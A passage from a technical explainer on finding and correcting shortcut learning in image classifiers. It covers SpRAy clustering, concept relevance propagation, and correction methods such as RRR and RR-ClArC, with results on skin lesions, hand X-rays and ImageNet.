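4. Apply spectral clustering, which finds groups of heatmaps that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.
5. Show the groups to a person.

Delzer and Bender give a common version of the calculation. The similarity of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

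$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program collects these values in a matrix $S$, adds up each row to get a diagonal matrix $D$, and computes the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1}S$. A large gap between two successive eigenvalues, in order of size, indicates well-separated groups. The number of eigenvalues below the gap suggests how many groups there are.

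Suppose two heatmaps highlight a lesion and two highlight a plaster. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, and the calculation leaves out each heatmap's similarity to itself. Every row of $S$ adds up to 1.2, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.33 is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, and its signs show which images belong together.

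Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on an older type of image classifier that does not use a neural network. It had been trained to recognise horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used SpRAy and found four groups of horse images. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, they highlighted a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's output for "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

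SpRAy also found a shortcut that the team had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A neural network trained on the same collection accepted only square images, so the others were padded at the edges. In images of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

A person still has to interpret the groups. Hurdles and source tags both lie outside the horse, and the clustering cannot determine whether either is a valid reason for the prediction. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues warn that an unusual group may also reflect valid medical evidence that the network rarely uses.

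Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works best when the artifact appears in about the same place in every image. A ruler at the top of one image and a ruler at the side of another produce heatmaps with little overlap. When Pahde and colleagues clustered heatmaps of melanomas in this way, images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot, while those with the dark circular edge of a microscope view formed a group.

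One remedy is to cluster relevance scores from inside the network. LRP assigns relevance to every internal activation as it works back to the pixels, and a channel, the output map of one filter, can respond to rulers wherever they appear in the image. Summing the scores within each channel, or taking their maximum, removes the information about position. When clustered by these scores, the ruler images did form a group. Anders and colleagues had already extended SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the results of the spectral analysis in two dimensions, so that a person can see the groups. *Reveal to Revise* builds on their work and also clusters internal scores.

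### Reading internal features with CRP

The loop's other search method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), examines the network's channels instead of groups of images. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents CRP as a way to show both which region of an image a network uses and what it recognises there. An ordinary heatmap might highlight a bird's head without showing whether the network used its colour, its shape or its eye.

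CRP changes one step of LRP. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of selected channels and sets the rest to zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, m_j R_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. The remaining relevance continues to the pixels as usual. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through that channel, and the sum of its scores gives the channel's total contribution.

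A heatmap for one image does not show what the channel responds to in general. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rank the images in a dataset by the channel's relevance and display the highest-ranked ones, cropped to the relevant parts. They call this relevance maximisation. The usual alternative ranks images by how strongly they activate the channel, but a strong activation may have no effect on the prediction. If all the top images show plasters, the channel probably represents plasters, and the network uses it.

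In a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, this procedure uncovered a watermark that the network used as a shortcut for recognising safes. One channel responded to the watermark's thin white letters, and a search for other classes that used the channel led to similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. Some were hard to see. The channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it would remove valid evidence for those classes.

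For one picture of a safe, the team also set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The watermark had supported the prediction, but the network could recognise the safe without it. CRP can therefore find an artifact that contributes to a prediction but is not necessary for it, and measuring the artifact's effect requires a further test.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people without expert knowledge could use these explanations. They trained one network to rely on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected particular predictions. Twenty-five participants used each explanation method. With CRP, they recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it did not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants who saw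 heatmaps from another common method, integrated gradients, did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence.

The participants knew which artifact to look for, so the study measured how well they could confirm a suspicion. Finding an unknown artifact is harder, because someone has to look through many channels and recognise a suspicious one. But the number of channels does not grow with the dataset, so CRP is practical for large collections.

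### The "L" marker in hand X-rays

Pahde and colleagues searched for shortcuts in networks that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their hands. Radiologists often place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark it as the left. The images are scaled so that all hands have a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside a small child's hand. A network can therefore estimate age from the relative size of the letter without using the bones.

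The team found this shortcut with CRP, but SpRAy produced no corresponding clusters. Their only explanation is that CRP can reveal systematic errors that do not form clusters. There may be a more specific reason. SpRAy can separate images when the network uses an artifact in some and valid features in others, as with horse images with and without a source tag. If the letter influences most predictions to some degree, there is no distinct group of affected images. The letter's size also varies gradually, so the explanations may change gradually too, without leaving a gap between groups.

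CRP doesn't need such a gap. A channel for the letter stands out because its most relevant images all show an "L", even if nearly every image in the dataset contains one. By contrast, in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues could not clearly see a brightness shift in chest X-rays when they compared channels, but SpRAy detected it easily. Brightening adds no recognisable object for a person to notice in a channel's top images, but the brightened images can still form a group with similar explanations.

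The letter also shows a limit of sample-level labels, because the network can estimate age from the letter's size, not just its presence. Giving equal weight to images with and without the letter would not remove the correlation between letter size and age among images that have it.

### From a suspicious feature to a biased test set

Once a person judges a feature spurious, the images in its SpRAy cluster or the top images for its CRP channel serve as labelled examples of the artifact. The program fits a CAV to these examples and computes a heatmap for each image, showing which pixels contribute to its position along the CAV. It then thresholds each heatmap to produce a mask. Developers can use the masks in RRR and CDEP, and reuse them for other networks.

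Pahde and colleagues also used the masks to test with real artifacts, cutting plasters and "L" markers out of random images and pasting them into test images. A pasted plaster no longer indicates a harmless lesion, and a pasted "L" can be the wrong size for the hand, so a network that relies on either will make more errors.

However, a pasted artifact can cover part of the lesion, so even a network that ignores plasters would lose accuracy. The difference between accuracy on original and biased images therefore overstates the effect of the shortcut. Comparing several networks on the same pasted images is more reliable, since they all lose the same information. A stricter test could paste artifacts away from the lesion or cover the same spots with skin, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches.

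For real artifacts, the measurements also depend on the quality of the automatic masks. If a mask misses the edge of a plaster, artifact relevance doesn't count the edge and the pasted copy doesn't include it, so neither measurement would detect a remaining response to the edge.

### The correction experiment

The team tested the correction methods on 25,331 skin images from ISIC 2019, covering eight classes of lesion, and 12,611 hand X-rays, covering five age ranges. The artifacts included plasters, "L" markers and one that the team inserted, the words "Clever Hans" with random size, position and rotation. The team added these words to 10% of the melanoma images and half of the X-rays from the youngest children.

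They trained three standard networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, from pretrained weights, then fine-tuned only the final classification layers for ten passes through the data. The five conditions were fine-tuning without a correction, RRR, CDEP, P-ClArC and A-ClArC. CDEP was unavailable for EfficientNet because existing versions did not support that network. They used validation performance to choose the strength of the RRR and CDEP penalties and the layer for ClArC.

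They also changed the RRR penalty to measure how closely the pattern of absolute gradients matches the mask, rather than how large the gradients inside the mask are. Shrinking all gradients by the same factor no longer reduces the penalty, so the network has to shift its sensitivity away from the artifact to lower it.

The table gives the results for the text planted on skin images. Each cell shows biased accuracy, original accuracy and artifact relevance, in that order. Every image in the biased test set has the text.

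| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.1% / 86.9% / 76.3% | 35.6% / 89.5% / 37.6% | 30.2% / 90.8% / 63.9% |
| RRR | 32.4% / 85.4% / 12.0% | 75.7% / 84.8% / 16.9% | 65.9% / 89.8% / 24.6% |
| CDEP | 18.9% / 86.9% / 78.4% | 59.4% / 87.9% / 22.2% | not available |
| P-ClArC | 19.1% / 85.4% / 76.1% | 34.4% / 89.1% / 33.6% | 29.8% / 90.5% / 62.5% |
| A-ClArC | 21.0% / 88.9% / 75.5% | 45.3% / 88.9% / 38.4% | 79.4% / 87.3% / 65.6% |

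On ResNet-18, RRR more than doubled accuracy on the biased images, from 35.6% to 75.7%, but lowered accuracy on the original images by 4.7 points. The uncorrected network had the same amount of fine-tuning, so the extra training alone does not explain the loss. If the original test images contain no planted text, as the team's description suggests, the correction made the network worse at classifying images without the shortcut. CDEP gained less on the biased images but lost only 1.6 points on the original ones.

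The real artifacts had a smaller effect, and correcting them brought smaller gains. For plasters, RRR on VGG-16 raised biased accuracy the most, from 71.5% to 74.4%, but lowered original accuracy from 80.1% to 78.0%. On the other two networks, no method improved biased accuracy by more than 0.7 points. For the "L" marker, A-ClArC on ResNet-18 gave the best result, raising biased accuracy from 66.6% to 74.4% without reducing original accuracy.

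Pahde and colleagues judged RRR the most consistent method because it reduced artifact relevance in every case and generally improved biased accuracy. The ClArC methods may have been at a disadvantage because the team computed the CAVs with a linear classifier instead of the covariance method. On hand X-rays with planted text, P-ClArC reduced VGG-16's original accuracy from 80.3% to 58.8%, and biased accuracy reached only 25.0%. Removing the direction evidently also affected valid features.

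### Why the correction failed on VGG-16

On VGG-16, RRR raised biased accuracy on the skin images from 19.1% to just 32.4%, and no other method got above 21.0%. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the planted text was too strong a signal for this network, and that it could not learn another way to classify the images when only the last layer was fine-tuned.

If the text changes the frozen activations so much that little information about the lesion remains, adjusting the final layers cannot recover what was lost. This fits the team's explanation, but they did not test it by fine-tuning more layers. Ten passes at a low learning rate may also have been too little training.

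The hand X-rays show that restricting fine-tuning to the last layers was not the only cause. The text reduced VGG-16's accuracy even further on these images, to 13.6%, but the same kind of fine-tuning largely worked. A-ClArC raised biased accuracy to 64.7% and RRR raised it to 58.5%, and neither method lowered original accuracy. Whether fine-tuning the last layers is enough therefore seems to depend on the images and what the earlier layers have learned from them, as well as on the type of network.

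### Why relevance and accuracy can disagree

With A-ClArC, EfficientNet's biased accuracy on the skin images rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, although artifact relevance also rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that ClArC encourages the network to develop other ways of reaching the right answer, rather than directly penalising the use of an artifact.

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the prediction. A-ClArC adds the artifact direction to images from all classes, which encourages the network to make the text contribute equally to every class's score but does not require that contribution to be zero.

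Suppose the lesion in an image contributes 1.0 to the score for "benign" and 0.8 to the score for "melanoma". Before correction, the text adds 3.0 only to "melanoma", which wins by 3.8 to 1.0. After correction, the text adds 3.0 to both scores, and "benign" wins by 4.0 to 3.8. The text no longer affects the choice, but it still supplies 75% of the winning score, compared with 79% before. A heatmap for the predicted class would therefore look much the same.

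Conversely, RRR reduced artifact relevance on VGG-16 from 76.3% to 12.0%, but the text still made most predictions on the biased skin images wrong. A small share of relevance can be enough to change a prediction when the scores are close. RRR also penalises gradients while LRP divides up the output score, so neither measures exactly the effect of adding the whole text to an image, which the biased test measures directly.

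### Correcting one artifact after another

The team also ran three rounds of the loop on the VGG-16 skin classifier, using RRR to correct for pen marks, then plasters, then rulers. In the table, cells with three values follow the same order.

| Penalties active | Artifact relevance | Biased accuracy | Original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% / 45.5% / 24.2% | 71.8% / 71.5% / 68.7% | 80.1% |
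| Pen marks | 13.1% / 35.0% / 21.3% | 72.2% / 72.6% / 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Pen marks, plasters | 12.8% / 16.8% / 16.8% | 72.3% / 74.6% / 68.6% | 79.7% |
| All three | 14.6% / 15.7% / 8.5% | 72.4% / 74.5% / 71.8% | 79.9% |

Each new round kept the earlier penalties active. The training images still contained the old correlations, so without a penalty on pen marks, the network could reduce its classification loss in a later round by using the marks again. A penalty on rulers might encourage this, because the network would have to replace the evidence it had taken from them. The team did not run a comparison without the earlier penalties, so the size of this risk is unknown. Relevance on pen marks rose slightly in the last round, from 12.8% to 14.6%, despite the penalty.

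Correcting the network for pen marks also reduced relevance on plasters from 45.5% to 35.0%, before any penalty on plasters. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the network represented the two artifacts with overlapping features, which they had seen in the CRP images for pen marks. After the first round, SpRAy showed a separate cluster of images with plasters, which dissolved once the team had corrected for plasters.

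Original accuracy fell by only 0.2 points over the three rounds. Biased accuracy improved by 0.6 points for pen marks, 3.0 for plasters and 3.1 for rulers, but these gains were modest compared with the fall in relevance. Biased accuracy remained well below original accuracy, although pasted artifacts that covered lesions may account for part of the difference.

The team found no new shortcuts during these rounds, but they caution that some might appear if developers retrain larger parts of a network to correct a strong bias. They had identified all three artifacts before the first round, so the experiment mainly tested whether successive corrections interfere with each other. How well the loop works on unknown artifacts depends on the search methods, which also determine when it stops. If the team had searched the bone-age networks with SpRAy alone, the loop could have ended while the networks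 still relied on the "L" marker.

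## Penalising a model's sensitivity to the bias direction

A-ClArC adds the artifact direction to the activations during fine-tuning, which only indirectly discourages the later layers from using it. RRR penalises the use of an artifact directly, but needs masks. Dreyer and colleagues combined the two ideas in Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC; AAAI 2024), which penalises the network when a small step along the artifact's CAV changes its output. Like the other ClArC methods, RR-ClArC needs only sample-level labels.

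### The loss and what it allows

Let $a(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ at a chosen layer, $f$ the function that the later layers apply to them to get a score, and $h$ the CAV. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues use for the TCAV score. It is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along $h$:

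$$\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{f(a+\epsilon h)-f(a)}{\epsilon}$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, the gradient of the score is $(3, 1)$ and $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. The sensitivity is $3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6$, so a step of 0.1 along $h$ raises the score by about 0.26. The penalty is $2.6^2 = 6.76$. If fine-tuning changes the gradient to $(4, -3)$, the sensitivity is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$ and the penalty is 0, although the score still depends strongly on both activations. A penalty on the squared norm of the whole gradient, like RRR with a full-image mask, would rise from 10 to 25. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity only along $h$, so the network can still use all directions perpendicular to it.

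A training step works as in RRR, but the backward pass stops at the chosen layer, and the program multiplies the gradient by $h$ instead of a mask. It squares the result to get the penalty, adds $\lambda$ times the penalty to the cross-entropy, and updates only the layers after the chosen one.

As in A-ClArC, the chosen layer and all layers before it stay frozen. Otherwise the network could learn to encode the plaster in a direction other than $h$ and keep using it without a penalty. Freezing also means that the revised model can only use valid features that the frozen layers already provide. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a developer could unfreeze all layers afterwards and fine-tune them on clean data.

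For a single linear layer with weights $w$, the loss is $(w \cdot h)^2$, which is zero for the weights that P-ClArC produces. In the example, P-ClArC would change the weights from $(3, 1)$ to $(1.44, -1.08)$ and make no further changes. RR-ClArC keeps training on the labels while it applies the loss, so it can strengthen the remaining weights, for instance to $(4, -3)$. With more activations, it can give more weight to other features that help recognise the lesion.

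### Correcting all classes or only one

A classifier with $k$ classes produces $k$ scores. RR-ClArC combines them with a vector $m$ that has one entry per class:

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla_a [\,m \cdot f(a(x))\,] \cdot h\big)^2 = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^k m_i s_i\Big)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the sensitivity of class $i$'s score to a step along $h$. Setting every $m_i$ to 1 to correct all classes can fail because the sensitivities can cancel. If the sensitivity to a plaster is 2.6 for the "benign" score and −2.6 for the "malignant" score, the sum is zero and so is the penalty, although the plaster strongly affects the prediction.

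Dreyer and colleagues therefore choose each $m_i$ at random as 1 or −1 for every image. In the example, equal signs give a penalty of 0 and opposite signs give $5.2^2 = 27.04$, so the average is 13.52, or $2.6^2 + 2.6^2$. With any number of classes, the products of different sensitivities average to zero, so the expected penalty is $\sum_i s_i^2$. It is zero only if no class score responds to $h$. This method takes one backward pass per image, whereas penalising each class separately would take one per class. In tests on VGG-16, random signs improved the correction only slightly over setting every entry to 1, so the sensitivities probably seldom cancelled completely.

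To correct a single class, the developer sets its entry to 1 and all others to 0. This can leave the bias in place, because a classifier's prediction depends on the differences between scores. Suppose a plaster adds 3 to the score for "benign". If the penalty covers only that class, the network could learn to subtract 3 from the score for "malignant" instead, and the prediction would stay the same. With two classes, penalising both is therefore safer.

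### Results on four artifacts

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method with the three inserted artifacts from their study of CAV alignment and with the collars in CelebA portraits, which already correlate with non-blond hair. They brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays from one age range by moving every pixel 30% of the way towards white, and hid text in 8% or 12.5% of the melanoma images, depending on the network. On ImageNet, they added timestamps to half of the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. To strengthen this shortcut, they also put timestamps on 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them "tench".

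They fine-tuned VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 for ten passes through each dataset, using CAVs from the last convolutional layer. All the ClArC methods used covariance-based CAVs. RRR used exact masks for the timestamps, full-image masks for the brightness shift and the hidden text, and masks made from CAV heatmaps for the collars. Every image in the biased test sets had the artifact. For CelebA, these images were real photographs of people with collars. The table gives clean accuracy followed by biased accuracy.

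| Artifact and network | Plain fine-tuning | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Brightness, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Hidden text, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
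| Hidden text, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| Hidden text, EfficientNet | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Timestamp, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Timestamp, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| Timestamp, EfficientNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
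| Collar, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| Collar, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| Collar, EfficientNet | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied with P-ClArC at 62.6% in the other, timestamps on VGG-16. On average, it raised biased accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 11.0 for A-ClArC, 7.1 for RRR and 3.1 for P-ClArC. Some of its leads were within the margin of error, including those over RRR on the collar images and its 0.3-point lead over P-ClArC for brightness on VGG-16, where the standard errors are 1.2 points.

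The advantage over RRR was largest for brightness, where RRR had no useful mask and gained between 0 and 5.3 points. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that RRR works only for artifacts with a definite location. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, since RRR gained about 6 points with exact masks for the timestamps and between 4 and 8 points with full-image masks for the hidden text.

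RR-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points on average, about as much as A-ClArC, but the loss varied widely. On the skin images with hidden text, VGG-16 gained 22.1 points of biased accuracy and lost only 1.9 of clean accuracy, while EfficientNet gained 12.7 and lost 5.5. EfficientNet's standard errors were below one point, so the team's statement that the method does not significantly hurt clean performance is too generous here. The team expects some loss when the artifact shares its direction with valid features.

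The drop from 96.6% to 92.0% for collars on EfficientNet is harder to interpret. The standard errors are 2.0 and 2.8 points, so the true loss could be small. Some of the loss could also be intended, because a missing collar is itself a clue to blond hair in this dataset. The gain on portraits with collars, from 58.3% to 77.6%, is well outside the margin of error.

P-ClArC was the least reliable method. On VGG-16 with collars, its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 56.6%, and its biased accuracy also fell. RR-ClArC kept 93.6% clean accuracy with the same type of CAV at the same layer, so it was possible to discourage the model from using this direction without much loss of clean accuracy. P-ClArC probably did worse because it changes the activations without letting the later layers adapt. On EfficientNet with hidden text, its clean accuracy fell even further, to 19.7%.

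### Low sensitivity does not remove the whole artifact

Dreyer and colleagues also measured the average absolute sensitivity to the CAV. RR-ClArC reduced it the most in every comparison except timestamps on VGG-16, where P-ClArC reached a slightly lower value. RR-ClArC's strong results here are unsurprising, because its loss penalises nearly the same quantity.

For the hidden text on VGG-16, average sensitivity fell by 97%, but biased accuracy was still 17.3 points below clean accuracy. One explanation is that the artifact's effect varies between images, so part of it lies outside $h$. The training images still contain the correlation, so the network can lower its cross-entropy by using that part. The loss also measures only how the score responds to very small steps along $h$. Because VGG-16 has several layers after the last convolution, a score that hardly changes for a small step can change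 a lot when the whole artifact appears.

Heatmaps are a separate check for artifacts with a definite location. For collars on VGG-16, RR-ClArC reduced artifact relevance from 13.6% to 2.3%. On EfficientNet, artifact relevance fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%, although the average sensitivity to the CAV was practically zero. RRR often reduced artifact relevance more than RR-ClArC did, as expected of a method that penalises pixels directly.

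### Teaching "tench" to ignore timestamps without harming "digital clock"

Features that resemble an artifact can be relevant to some classes. The digits in a timestamp, for example, are irrelevant to recognising a fish but resemble those on a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether RR-ClArC could correct "tench" without affecting such classes.

They added timestamps to images from every class and, for each network, picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG-16, these included "digital clock", "scoreboard", "web site" and "menu". They then compared each corrected network with one fine-tuned without the correction, using images without timestamps, both for these classes and for the rest of ImageNet.

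On VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on the selected classes. RR-ClArC caused a similar drop when it penalised all classes. When it penalised only the "tench" score, accuracy on the selected classes stayed about the same, and RRR also preserved it when applied only to "tench". A network can thus keep using digits to recognise clocks while being penalised for using them to recognise fish. The 20 selected classes make up only 2% of the 1,000 in ImageNet, so average accuracy would hardly reveal the damage from the broader corrections.

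On ResNet-18, however, P-ClArC raised accuracy on the selected classes. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to P-ClArC adding some of the timestamp direction to images that had less of it than average, which can help classes that rely on related features.

If only the "tench" score is corrected, the other scores can still respond to timestamps. For example, a timestamp could still raise a fish photograph's score for "digital clock". A compromise would be to set $m$ to random signs for most classes and zeros for the few that need digits, although Dreyer and colleagues did not test this. Someone would have to decide which classes to exempt, since sample-level labels for the artifact do not identify them.

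*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) instead applies P-ClArC only when the network predicts an affected class or a detector finds the artifact. This makes the correction selective without fine-tuning.

### The effect of CAV type and penalty strength

RR-ClArC depends on the quality of its CAV. When Dreyer and colleagues repeated the correction on VGG-16 with different CAVs, covariance-based CAVs gave the highest biased accuracy for all three inserted artifacts. This matches their finding that these CAVs aligned best with the artifact's actual effect.

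Alignment matters partly because a gradient with no component along the CAV can still have one along the true artifact direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, that component can be up to $\sin\theta$ times the gradient's length. This limit is 44% when the alignment, $\cos\theta$, is 0.9, and 80% when it is 0.6. In the second case, the network could reduce the penalty to zero and remain very sensitive to the artifact.

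Strengthening the penalty raised biased accuracy up to a point, after which the penalty interfered with classification and accuracy fell. Artifact relevance or background attribution in the heatmaps was lowest near this point for the images with timestamps, collars, brightness shifts and hidden text. When the penalty was stronger than this, the heatmaps for X-rays and skin images no longer highlighted sensible regions. Networks with a stronger penalty could converge after a single pass through the data, while those with a weak penalty needed more. With very strong penalties, further training lowered accuracy.

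The best value of $\lambda$ varies between networks. For the X-rays, it was $10^8$ on VGG-16 and $5 \times 10^{11}$ on EfficientNet. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values and chose the one that performed best on validation images. As with RRR, biased validation images can skew this search towards a weak penalty. Delzer and Bender built this difficulty into their 2026 re-test of the method.

The form of the penalty mattered less. Squared sensitivity, absolute sensitivity and the cosine between the gradient and the CAV gave similar results. Using RRR's summed log probabilities instead of the class scores was less stable. It strongly increased clean accuracy on the X-rays but failed to correct the timestamp shortcut.

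### Training time

RR-ClArC increased training time on VGG-16 by about 20% on average, while RRR increased it by about 73%. RRR computes gradients back to the pixels, whereas RR-ClArC computes them only back to the CAV's layer. Most of RR-ClArC's average increase comes from CelebA, where training took 67% longer. On the other three datasets, it took 2% to 10% longer.

The difference was much larger on EfficientNet. One pass through the skin images took 105 seconds with plain fine-tuning, 108 with RR-ClArC and 1,383 with RRR. A-ClArC takes about as long as plain fine-tuning. Searching for $\lambda$ adds far more time to RR-ClArC than the slower passes do, because each value requires a separate fine-tuning run.

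### Which layer to revise

Dreyer and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected its activations to separate different concepts most clearly. They did not compare it with other layers for RR-ClArC, and they call the best choice an open question. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) suggests that its own method, which weakens activations in selected image regions at test time, may not have targeted the most effective layer. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) still lists where to intervene in a network among the open questions.

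Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated where in a network shortcuts arise. They divided networks into six successive blocks and trained them on two versions of the same dataset, a clean one in which the artifact was unrelated to the class and a skewed one in which it nearly always matched the class. The shortcuts were digits blended into the corners of small CIFAR-10 photographs, the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA.

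A network trained on skewed data makes more errors on clean test images, and the researchers asked which blocks cause this excess error. They trained hybrid networks in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from skewed data, and measured two effects:

- Spurious feature encoding is the part of the excess error that disappears when certain blocks come from the clean network and the rest learn from skewed data.
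- Core feature forgetting is the part that remains when certain blocks come from the skewed network and the rest learn from clean data.

No block accounted for all of either effect. In the pretrained networks, early and middle blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, while forgetting occurred mainly in the last layers. The table sums the contributions that Tsoy and Konstantinov report for a pretrained ResNet-18 when almost all training images contained the correlation.

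| Share of the excess error | Corner digits | Backgrounds | Gender and hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining if only the last layer learns from clean data | 24.2% | 33.3% | 20.1% |
| Remaining if the last two blocks learn from clean data | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| Avoided if the first four blocks come from the clean network | 84.6% | 64.5% | 29.7% |

The first row supports revising the last layers of the network. Using clean data for the last layer alone removed between two thirds and four fifths of the excess error, so the earlier layers had kept most of the valid information. This agrees with the success of DFR. A method that froze everything before the last layer would not be able to remove the rest of the error.

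Judging by the second row, freeing one more block would make it possible to correct almost all of the error. Computing the CAV at an earlier layer might therefore help RR-ClArC on a ResNet. However, the hybrid networks learned from clean data, while RR-ClArC has to find the valid features in biased data. An earlier CAV also makes the backward pass longer, and the artifact may not correspond to a single direction in that layer.

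The third row shows how much the location depends on the artifact. The first four blocks contributed most of the encoding for corner digits but less than a third for gender and hair colour. A small vision transformer encoded the corner digits mainly in its second and third blocks, while ResNet-18 encoded them mainly in its third and fourth. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore recommend choosing layers separately for each dataset and architecture.

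Their measurements helped predict whether freezing blocks or changing learning rates would reduce a shortcut, but not whether changing the penalty on large weights would. They did not test RR-ClArC or any other method that uses CAVs. Measuring the contributions also requires a clean version of the training data, and a developer who had one could train on it instead. For RR-ClArC, a more practical approach is to compute CAVs at a few layers, run the correction with each, and compare clean and biased accuracy on held-out images.

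## Accuracy lost when valid features are suppressed

Comparing clean accuracy before and after a revision can reveal a problem but not its cause. P-ClArC reduced VGG-16's clean accuracy on the CelebA portraits by 37 points, possibly because it used a poor direction or because the later layers needed retraining. Depending on the cause, a developer might need a better direction, a correction limited to certain classes, more trainable layers, or another correction for a different artifact.

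### Overlap between the bias direction and a valid one

Suppose a plaster moves the activations along the unit vector $h$, an irregular border moves them along the unit vector $u$, and the cosine of the angle between the two is $u \cdot h = 0.6$. If the next layer uses $u$ as its weights for "malignant", one unit of irregularity adds $u \cdot u = 1$ to that score. Projecting out $h$ turns the shift $u$ into $u - 0.6h$, and the same irregularity now adds only

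$$u \cdot (u - 0.6h) = 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

If a valid feature's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with $h$, projecting out $h$ leaves 64% of the layer's response to that feature. A cosine of 0.3 would leave 91%, and a cosine of 0.9 would leave 19%. Evidence perpendicular to $h$ keeps its full strength, so the projection can change predictions. Suppose the valid feature adds 1.0 to "malignant" and another feature, perpendicular to $h$, adds 0.8 to "benign". The classifier labels the lesion malignant before the projection and benign after it, because the malignant score falls to 0.64 while the benign score stays at 0.8.

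Further training can recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining shift $u - 0.6h$ still has length 0.8, and multiplying the weights along it by 1.56 restores the full response. RR-ClArC can make this adjustment, but P-ClArC can't because it does no training. But larger weights also amplify unrelated variation in the same activations, so the recovery may be incomplete.

Bareeva and colleagues found such overlap in a ResNet-18 trained on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. They had added a green box to some training images and labelled these as class 1. P-ClArC assumes that images without the box all have about the same position along the box's CAV, but their positions varied considerably, and class 1 birds without the box were high on it. In skin images, the direction for a bright reflection also responded to pale skin and white patches, features that could matter for the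 diagnosis.

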